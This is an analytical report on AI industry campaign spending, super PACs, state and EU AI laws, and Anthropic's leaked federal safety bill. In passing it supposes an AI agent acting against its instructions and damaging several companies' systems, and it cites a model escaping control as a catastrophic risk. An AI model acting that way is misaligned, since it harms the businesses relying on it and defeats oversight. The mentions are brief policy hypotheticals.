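Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Its Democratic arm is Think Big and its Republican arm is American Mission. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

The network disclosed $80.8 million in donations, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These four people supplied about 93% of the disclosed money. They gave under their own names, though press reports often describe the donations as coming from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI.

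The announced totals were much higher. By April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Donations to the nonprofit and unpaid promises may account for part of the difference. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in all. But Greg Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

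Pressure from OpenAI's employees seems to have driven that decision. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages about the dispute. The investor Ron Conway, whose firm SV Angel had given $500,000, also came to regret the donation, according to an associate cited in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The main committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

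Meta ran its own committees with company money. They concentrated on state elections, so federal filings contain little about them. Harbath, a former Facebook policy director who writes about technology and elections, puts the spending at $65 million. That figure dates from early in the campaign, so the final total may differ. The focus on state races makes sense for a company worried about state laws, but it does not show which laws Meta would accept.

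In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic told reporters that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presents the gift as campaign support, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The restriction may have made little difference, because the group could use Anthropic's money for policy work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns. Sledge also links to a July Reuters story about a $20 million donation, so Anthropic may have given $40 million in total.

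#### Executives and staff

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff who donated were on the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First in May, and five employees gave it another $2.2 million, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that examined federal filings up to June 2026. Forty-five employees gave a total of $254,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

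Political donors at OpenAI were divided. While Brockman was funding Leading the Future, 16 employees gave $86,000 to Bores, and another gave $200,000 to a group supporting him. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's network (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Sam Altman gave only $7,000, to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced an AI safety bill. Mission Local found roughly $320,000 in donations at Google DeepMind, of which one engineer gave $250,000 to Public First.

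These donors are a tiny and unusual part of each workforce. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that AI workers are freer to disagree with their employers because their skills are scarce. Many also own shares in their companies, so if stricter rules help Anthropic, its employees' donations may serve their finances as well as their beliefs. A financial motive is less likely for the OpenAI employees, who were opposing a campaign that their company's president backed with $25 million.

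| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Meta | Company | $65 million (early figure) | Its own committees |
| Anthropic | Company | At least $20 million | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | $1 million | Public First |
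| Five Anthropic employees | Personal | $2.2 million | Public First |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Personal | More than $215,000 | Guardrails Alliance |

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

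The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost the race for Congress, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher rejected both camps. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its preferred candidate lost. One race isn't enough to tell whether either campaign changed the result, since Lasher had other advantages, including the support of leading New York Democrats.

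Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other legislators. It copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against critics in 2024. This effect is hard to measure because outsiders will probably never hear about a bill that a legislator quietly drops to avoid such a campaign. At least one candidate was not frightened, a Utah Republican named Doug Fiefia who had faced White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

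### What happened in November

Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million of that to Leading the Future, so its opponents spent roughly as much.

After the New York primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's only large expenditure in such a race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with about $20 million unspent.

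Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent much of its general-election money on candidates who were going to win anyway. Such spending may earn some goodwill from the winners, but their victories are poor evidence that voters liked the super PAC's policies.

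Leading the Future's losses are poor evidence too. Across all groups, only 44% of outside money in general-election races backed a winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). The big Republican super PACs did far worse, and one put just 3% of its $345 million behind winners. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats in a year when Democrats won by wide margins. Most of the Republicans whom pro-safety groups backed in close races also lost.

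Analysts disagree about how much AI itself mattered. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* (The Information) credits the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped decide key races. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Both sides could be partly right, since AI affects how voters see jobs, electricity bills and corruption.

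Data centres are the only AI issue that voters voted on directly. According to Stan, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone who opposes a data centre nearby may have no opinion about outside evaluations of frontier models.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the election results to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's super PACs and to lead companies to soften their opposition to regulation. If so, company endorsements in 2027 will be harder to interpret, because some will come from companies that have decided they cannot win.

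### Why donations are a poor guide to a company's position

A donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an unreliable guide to the company's position on state AI laws. Brockman helped fund an $8 million campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had praised six months earlier. OpenAI also endorsed the stricter Illinois law in May 2026, while the campaign was under way. The donation suggested that OpenAI would oppose such laws, which it did in Massachusetts but not in Illinois.

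However, Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future. OpenAI says that employees who make political donations speak only for themselves, but that is harder to believe of the executive who runs its lobbying than of a researcher.

A donation can also serve several purposes. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Their aim could have been to influence AI rules, export policy or politics in general, or to gain access to the White House. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It presumably cared more about having an ally in a safe seat than about passing the bill.

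The advertisements also reveal little about policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement praised investment in technology but did not explicitly mention AI.

Anthropic's spending matches its public positions more closely, since it funded advocacy for stronger safeguards and endorsed laws that required them. But the federal bill it circulated in October would have overridden state laws, which is also Leading the Future's main aim. The two sides disagree mostly about what should replace those laws, a disagreement that doesn't appear in a list of donations.

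Looking only at campaign money also misses companies that prefer to lobby. Spending on AI lobbying reached $130 million in 2025, well above the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the elections. Bloomberg Law reports that Microsoft and Alphabet each spent millions on lobbying. Neither company is among Leading the Future's largest disclosed donors.

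## Which side do businesses that use AI models take?

Businesses that use AI models have fought hard over rules on discrimination and consumer harm, which bind them directly, but have mostly ignored laws on catastrophic risk. In Colorado and Europe, most business groups put more effort into reducing or delaying their legal duties than into shifting them to others, though some businesses do want the duties to fall on AI developers instead.

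### The deployer's problem

A deployer, such as a bank that uses AI to help decide on loans, can check its decisions for bias because it has the applications and outcomes. It can't easily find out what went into the model's training. The developer knows that, but usually doesn't see how the bank uses the model's answers.

Suppose 1,000 banks use the same AI model, and testing it costs $2 million. If the law requires the developer to run the test, and the developer passes on the full cost, each bank pays $2,000 for a result it probably couldn't have produced itself. If the law instead requires every bank to run the test, the banks pay $2 billion in total for the same information. The developer may well prefer the second law, because it pays nothing under it. A rule on developers can still hurt the banks if it delays a better model or drives a cheap one off the market.

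A developer may also pass a duty on to a customer by contract, for example with a clause that makes the bank pay any claims. If the two sides could bargain freely, it would hardly matter which of them the law gave the duty to, because the price would adjust. But small customers often have to accept standard terms, and Cen and colleagues warn that the companies controlling scarce resources at the top of the AI supply chain can set prices and influence the risks that others face. Deployers would therefore be expected to favour duties on developers, and developers to favour duties on use.

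### How opposition to climate policy spread

A rule can also affect companies that it doesn't name. A carbon tax makes aluminium more expensive, so it hurts companies that buy aluminium and those that sell ore to the smelters. In *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*, Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) tested whether such companies join the opposition.

Cory and colleagues identified over 80 public coalitions on American climate policy, with more than 13,000 members, and 27 of the coalitions opposed action. Most of the firms and associations in these 27 had no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity. Firms that bought from heavy emitters, or sold more to them, were much more likely to join an opposing coalition. The wider group of opponents did 66% of all US lobbying on climate policy, though some of that lobbying may have been about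 details of bills they could accept.

The AI safety laws passed so far give AI developers' customers less reason to object than a carbon tax gives the customers of the companies it covers. A carbon tax adds to the cost of every tonne, while these laws impose mostly fixed costs. In the earlier example, four outside evaluations a year would have cost Anthropic about 0.16% of its revenue in September 2025. If Anthropic had passed on all of that, a business spending $1 million a year on its models would have paid $1,600 more, which is hardly enough to justify lobbying against the rule.

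Customers can also switch suppliers instead of lobbying. *Rewiring Supply Chains Through Uncoordinated Climate Policy* (Benincasa, Carradori and colleagues, 2024) found that suppliers covered by California's cap-and-trade programme were more likely to lose customers than similar suppliers outside it. The effect was stronger for suppliers that faced heavy competition or sold standardised products. A business that uses an AI model over the internet may be able to switch suppliers faster than a factory can. Switching would help less if a rule delayed every frontier model at once, so customers would then have more reason to object.

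### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. The law covered AI that helps make "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination. Simon writes in *Colorado's AI Act* that Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsors called for changes within weeks.

The act never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

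#### The deal that failed in August 2025

The clearest test of the prediction came in a special session of the Colorado legislature in August 2025. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez proposed SB 4, a bill to move some of the burden to developers from deployers, which included schools, local governments and police forces. Unions and consumer groups supported the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), while the technology industry and schools backed a rival bill that would only have delayed the existing law.

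Developers' opposition to SB 4 fits the prediction, but the schools' preference for delay does not. Schools would have gained from a law that put more of the work on their suppliers, though a delay would have postponed all of the schools' work. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that associations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February.

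The negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday night, but it collapsed by Monday, mainly over liability. A late amendment would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer groups, unions and educators had reached agreement but that "big tech didn't like the bill", which would be almost exactly the predicted split.

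But Rodriguez's account leaves out the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which represents many deployers and also opposed joint liability. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reports that the chamber called the provision "harmful". The chamber's president, Loren Furman, said the changes would have increased legal risks for all businesses.

Deployers had a reason to worry about joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the full damages from any company found at fault. Suppose a court awards $1 million to a rejected job applicant and finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the employer pays $1 million instead of $300,000. The developer likewise owes the full amount if the employer can't pay. Joint liability therefore worries any developer or deployer whose partner might be unable to pay.

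Simon cites Axios Denver's count of roughly 150 lobbyists hired by more than 100 companies and organisations to shape SB 4. Amazon and major health care companies each hired more than one. The count shows how much both deployers and developers cared about the bill, but not what each of them asked for.

#### The law that passed in 2026

Polis then set up a working group that included industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The group's draft became SB 189, which passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1 in May 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

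The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), divides duties between developers and deployers roughly by what each knows. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, where it shouldn't be used, what kinds of data it was trained on and how to monitor it. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system in an important decision. If the decision is unfavourable, they must also explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

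SB 189 divides liability for discrimination by fault. A developer isn't liable if a deployer uses the system in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. The law also voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a developer with strong bargaining power can no longer use its standard terms to make a customer pay for the developer's discriminatory acts.

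Deployers mostly accepted this bargain:

- The Colorado Hospital Association supported SB 189. According to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), it also favoured extra safeguards where no Colorado-based health care provider oversees an AI tool. That is close to the predicted position, since such safeguards would fall largely on outside companies.
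- The Colorado Chamber first asked for amendments, but The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* lists it among the supporters by the time the bill passed, alongside the ACLU of Colorado.
- Comcast expected to feel the law mainly in its hiring. Its vice president Liz Peetz called the bill "slightly better than 205", meaning the 2024 act, in The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).
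- Adam Burrows of Range Ventures, a venture capital firm, called the bill a massive improvement. His one objection was that companies lose the right to fix a violation before facing enforcement in 2030, which he thought unfair to start-ups founded later.

Alston & Bird notes that SB 189 has no exemption for small deployers, but its lighter duties seem to have mattered more to start-ups, which objected less than might have been expected. Peetz thought small companies would find SB 189 easier than the 2024 act because they would no longer have to assess an AI system's faults in the same depth.

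The frontier developer xAI took the most hostile position. It sued Colorado over the 2024 act, arguing that the law violated developers' right to free speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case.

#### The dispute over the details

Despite support for the law, technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general in October 2026 to change the rules for carrying it out, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Banks may have had a particular grievance, since Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that SB 189 ended conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses. Lenders can still use the notices that federal credit law requires if those notices also contain the information Colorado requires.

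*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation representing more than three million businesses. The draft rules would make a deployer name each source of the personal data behind a decision, and would presume that the deployer knows where its suppliers got their data. The chamber called this infeasible and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

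The chamber has a good case on the data sources. The statute requires a deployer to disclose them only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information, so presuming that the deployer knows everything goes beyond the statute. But the chamber proposed that deployers report only categories of sources, rather than asking Colorado to make developers supply more. Its proposal would leave consumers with less information and give nobody a new duty. An association whose members include both developers and deployers can more easily agree to remove a duty than to move it from one group to the other.

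### Software makers are on both sides

Companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP sell AI tools to other businesses, often building them on models from frontier developers. They are customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, but in Colorado they also count as developers of the hiring or lending software they sell. All three belong to the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose other members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

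BSA opposed SB 189's liability provisions in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter it sent six days before the bill passed. It argued that a developer often can't know how a customer made a decision, and that the customer is generally best placed to judge its own use of the system. This is the position predicted for developers.

BSA accepted some duties on its members. In a 2024 presentation on the original act, it listed the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes among the things it appreciated. Two years later it objected more strongly to a law that had dropped most of those requirements but could make developers liable for discrimination. Its members seem to prefer predictable paperwork to open-ended legal risk. Workday has a specific reason to, because a federal court in California has let job applicants pursue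 a discrimination case against it over screening software that employers used.

BSA's policy paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* adds a separate role for "integrators", which put another company's model into their own product. An integrator usually knows little about the model's original training and can't see what its customers do with the product. Salesforce or SAP could therefore want more information from frontier developers while resisting liability to customers. The paper avoids that conflict by calling for duties that fit each company's role. OpenAI and its customers can both support this as long as the duties aren't specified.

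### The European pause letter

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. The signers included companies that mostly use AI in other industries, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Philips, as well as the French AI developer Mistral. They said unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back.

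The letter's signatories asked for a pause to the act's rules for general-purpose models as well as to its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. The rules for general-purpose models require developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, which is the kind of information deployers lack. Deployers who mainly wanted duties on developers would probably have asked to keep these rules.

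The signers may have feared that the model rules would delay new products, or they may have wanted Mistral's support. Large industrial companies also build their own AI systems, so some would have had a developer's duties too. That same month, the heads of SAP and Siemens called for a broader revision of Europe's digital rules instead of a pause.

The Commission refused at first, and the model rules began on schedule in August 2025. In November it proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. In May 2026, EU negotiators reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

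European deployers therefore got much of what they wanted on the rules that affected them most, and the duties on model developers stayed in place. The letter probably wasn't the main cause, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late and the US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

### Why deployers are quiet about frontier bills

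Few hospitals, banks or retailers have taken a position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Massachusetts proposal in their own names, partly because these measures have little effect on prices and put no duties on deployers. Under Colorado's law, by contrast, an employer must follow set steps each time it rejects an applicant with the help of AI.

Frontier laws also don't provide the kind of assurance most deployers need. A bank learns little about whether a model treats loan applicants fairly from a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a stranger used the same model in an attack, the bank would probably not be liable. It would share any benefit from preventing the attack with everyone else, so it has little reason to spend money or annoy an important supplier by campaigning for a safety law.

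Businesses that use AI models look more hostile to safety regulation when judged by their trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every industry, opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. But the members who care most about frontier AI are usually technology companies, so its opposition is weak evidence of what a hospital or supermarket thinks.

### What could bring deployers in

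Businesses that use AI models would have the strongest reason to take part if an accident happened inside one of them. Many now let AI agents read their files and run their software. If a model acted against its instructions and damaged several companies' systems, tests for loss of control would become useful to ordinary customers, and some might support outside evaluations like those in the Massachusetts proposal. They might just as likely ask for the right to sue the developer and leave the testing to the developer.

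Insurers could have a similar effect without an accident. Some have already tried to exclude AI claims from business policies. If an insurer covered only businesses whose AI model had passed an outside evaluation, customers of untested models would want the developers to have them evaluated. A law that made the results public would save each business from having to negotiate for them.

Deployers would be more likely to oppose strict rules if those rules could interrupt their access to models. Replit and other companies that build on open-weight models spoke up quickly in July 2026, when a ban on Chinese models looked possible. A business that depends on one model would likewise have good reason to oppose a federal power to block that model, unless the law gave existing customers time to switch.

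## Do public positions reflect interest, conviction or pressure?

Conviction explains more of Anthropic's record than of any other frontier developer's, but the federal bill it circulated in 2026 would have protected the company more than its public statements suggested. OpenAI's positions have followed the political climate more closely than Anthropic's. Most endorsements don't reveal a company's motive, because interest, conviction and outside pressure often lead to the same position.

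### What a company wants and what it says

*Oppose, Support, or Hedge* (Meckling, 2015) explains a company's political strategy by whether a rule would help or hurt it and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that expects to lose will oppose the rule when pressure is weak and hedge when pressure is strong, for example by backing a mild rule to prevent a harsh one. A company that expects to gain will support the rule when pressure is strong and mostly stay uninvolved when it is weak.

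Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, adds the effect of a company's reputation with investors, campaigners, politicians and the rest of its industry. Suppose a rule would cost an oil company $20 million a year, but the company expects the rule to improve the whole industry's reputation and so save the company $30 million in borrowing and hiring costs. The company would prefer the rule, but might still oppose it in public if other oil companies would punish it for saying so. Drahos calls this strategic opposition.

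| | Outside pressure favours the rule | Outside pressure is against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company would prefer the rule | Genuine support | Strategic opposition (Drahos) or staying out (Meckling) |
| Company would prefer no rule | Strategic support, which Meckling calls hedging | Genuine opposition |

Companies can feel outside pressure to support a rule they think is certain to pass. They have little to gain from fighting it, and may get more influence over the details by supporting it.

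Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, expect strategic support to revert quickly to opposition if the political climate changes. They expect support to last longer when a company's economic interests have changed, as when American and European airlines discovered in the 1990s that more open competition increased demand for flights.

None of these models leaves much room for conviction. Vormedal and Meckling define a sincere position as one that matches the company's economic interests, so a chief executive who accepted lower profits to prevent a catastrophe would be hard to classify. They acknowledge that a company's leaders and culture affect how it understands its interests. But evidence that an AI company genuinely supports a rule would not show whether it does so for money or out of belief.

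### How oil companies split over methane

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas facilities. The EPA set limits on leaks from new facilities in June 2016, under President Obama. The Trump administration removed the limits, and the Biden administration restored them. Because the rule stayed much the same, Drahos could study how companies' positions changed with their circumstances. The study draws on 71 confidential interviews, 28 of them with people from oil and gas companies or their trade associations, and on internal documents that a congressional inquiry released.

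Under Obama, the trade associations and more than thirty companies publicly opposed the rule or asked for a weaker one. A few companies privately favoured federal limits, but none said so in public. An executive at one of them recalled of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest trade association, "We weren't going to take on API." Executives also feared that supporting one rule would lead to more, since limits on new facilities would require the EPA to regulate the much larger number of existing ones.

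The industry split after Trump took office. ExxonMobil was the first to come out for federal regulation, followed by BP, Shell and Equinor, and 12 companies had done so by the end of Trump's first term. Several things had changed:

- Finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and some large companies were already doing it.
- States had passed differing rules, and a company operating in several of them could prefer one national standard.
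- Investors were pressing harder. A group with $100 billion in assets wrote to oil companies about methane in late 2015. By August 2019, investors with over $5.5 trillion were asking them to support federal rules.
- Companies worried that leaks were ruining the reputation of natural gas as a cleaner fuel. Fixing their own leaks would not solve this if others kept leaking.

Smaller producers suspected another motive, and accused the largest companies of "culling the herd" with costs that only the largest could afford. People at three of the supporting companies denied this. Drahos thinks this motive may have played some part, but that worry about the future of gas mattered more.

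Most of the industry still backed the repeal. Regulation would have cost many small producers more than they wanted to pay, and investors mostly didn't pressure them. Some larger companies privately told the Trump administration that they disagreed with the repeal, but kept quiet in public to stay on good terms. Breaking ranks could also make a company unwelcome among its peers. One executive compared their company afterwards to a cousin nobody would have missed at a family holiday.

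When Biden became president in 2021, Democrats controlled Congress and could restore the limits by a simple majority. API then announced its support for federal regulation, and four more companies joined the original 12. Internal documents show that API wanted a say in the regulation. Drahos reasonably treats much of this later support as strategic.

The earlier support is better evidence of a genuine preference, because those companies spoke up while the government was removing the limits. But an endorsement was unlikely to stop the repeal, so a company could please its investors without expecting to pay for compliance any time soon. The companies supported some kind of federal limit, but Drahos could not establish how strict a limit they would have accepted. Methane limits are also unusually easy for companies to support, because they can sell the gas they capture.

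The methane case suggests that an AI company's silence doesn't always mean it agrees with its trade associations. Google, Microsoft or Amazon might privately accept a state bill that their associations oppose, but decide that saying so isn't worth a quarrel with other members. AI companies also face much less pressure from investors to support safety laws than the oil majors faced to support methane regulation, so they lack one of the main reasons the oil industry split.

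### The home state effect

Companies that already follow state rules tend to resist similar national rules less. Meckling and Trachtman (2023) tested this in *The home state effect* by studying how American electric utilities responded to the Clean Power Plan, Obama's attempt to limit carbon emissions from power stations. Utilities in states with stronger climate policies were less likely to oppose the plan in court and more likely to support it.

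Part of the explanation is that utilities that had already built wind farms to satisfy their states would need to spend less to satisfy the federal government. A federal law might also relieve them of some state duties. Utilities depend on state officials for many later decisions too, and may back those officials' positions to keep their goodwill.

When Meckling and Trachtman studied which utilities joined campaign coalitions on climate policy, state politics seemed to matter more than money already spent. Earlier state policy had a clearer effect in the case of the Clean Power Plan. They expect past spending to move most companies from opposition to neutrality, but not to support.

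For AI, the home state effect can help explain changes over time, such as OpenAI's acceptance of the Illinois audits, but not the split between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and must obey California's law, so the effect can't explain why they disagreed about Massachusetts. It also suggests that Congress would meet less resistance to a national transparency law now than in 2024, because the large developers already write most of the documents it would require. Much of their support would probably depend on preemption, since relief from state duties is part of what a national law could offer them.

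### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which it called for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against misuse of that power. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals.

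The bill that *Politico* published on 16 October was an attempt to turn this framework into law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the draft was Anthropic's and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The 37-page text was unfinished, with some penalties left blank (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

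Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft barred every other agency from suspending a model. States would have lost their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

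Anthropic's draft was stricter than existing law in some ways. Its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a tenth of California's. Hashim thinks it also improved on the provisions on security, loss of containment and automated AI research in the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill. But in August Anthropic had endorsed evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts, under standards set by the attorney general. The draft would have replaced those with less frequent evaluations under no official standards.

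#### What the critics thought

Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm a suspension might do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are today, because states could no longer seek them on grounds of catastrophic risk.

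The other explanation is that Anthropic was afraid of the Trump administration, and it had reason to be. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the Commerce Department had restricted two of the company's models in June, and that the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI policy, accepts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government might abuse a power to block AI deployments, but thinks Anthropic put its business first.

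Fear of a hostile administration explains some of the draft's terms better than others. A company with that fear would want a judge to decide without deferring to officials, and only one agency to have the power. It might also prefer evaluators that the government could not license or dismiss. But the fear does not explain why the draft would take away states' power to suspend a model, or why it would have a court consider the harm of acting but not the harm of waiting, since those terms would protect a developer from any government, including a careful one.

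A third possibility is that Anthropic wrote a draft it thought the current Congress might pass. Republicans controlled both chambers when the company last edited the draft on 29 September, and many of them would not accept a safety law without limits on state regulation. This could explain the preemption clause even if Anthropic disliked it, but it probably doesn't explain the weak standards for evaluators.

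#### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company hoped to see in law. He said preemption should be narrow and that the next version would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the court's role by comparing it to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety. He said the damage thresholds came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

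Mowshowitz replied that American workplace safety law already lets officials get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He would have the government suspend a dangerous model first and then let the company challenge the decision quickly in court. Suspending first seems better for the risks Anthropic itself describes. A wrongful suspension costs a developer some weeks of sales, but it may be impossible to undo a release that lets a model escape or helps someone make a biological weapon.

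In December Amodei went further than Cimino. He said that he had not read the text before it circulated and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). A Chinese translation of his post, in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), has him conceding that the document should not have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support five measures:

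- internal risk assessments
- mandatory tests and audits
- evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI
- a power to delay or block dangerous releases

Federal law would serve mainly as a floor under state laws.

Amodei's account fits poorly with the spokesperson's praise for the same text in October. If he had not read the draft, the draft is weaker evidence of his own beliefs but still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were prepared to ask for. Cimino promised changes within days of the leak, before the November elections, so criticism from safety advocates probably did more than the Democratic victory to change the company's position.

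### The case for conviction

Anthropic has taken several positions despite pressure against them. In 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws while Congress was considering it, and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The White House's AI adviser later accused the company of regulatory capture. If Anthropic had cared only about political favour, it would have kept quiet, as most of its competitors did.

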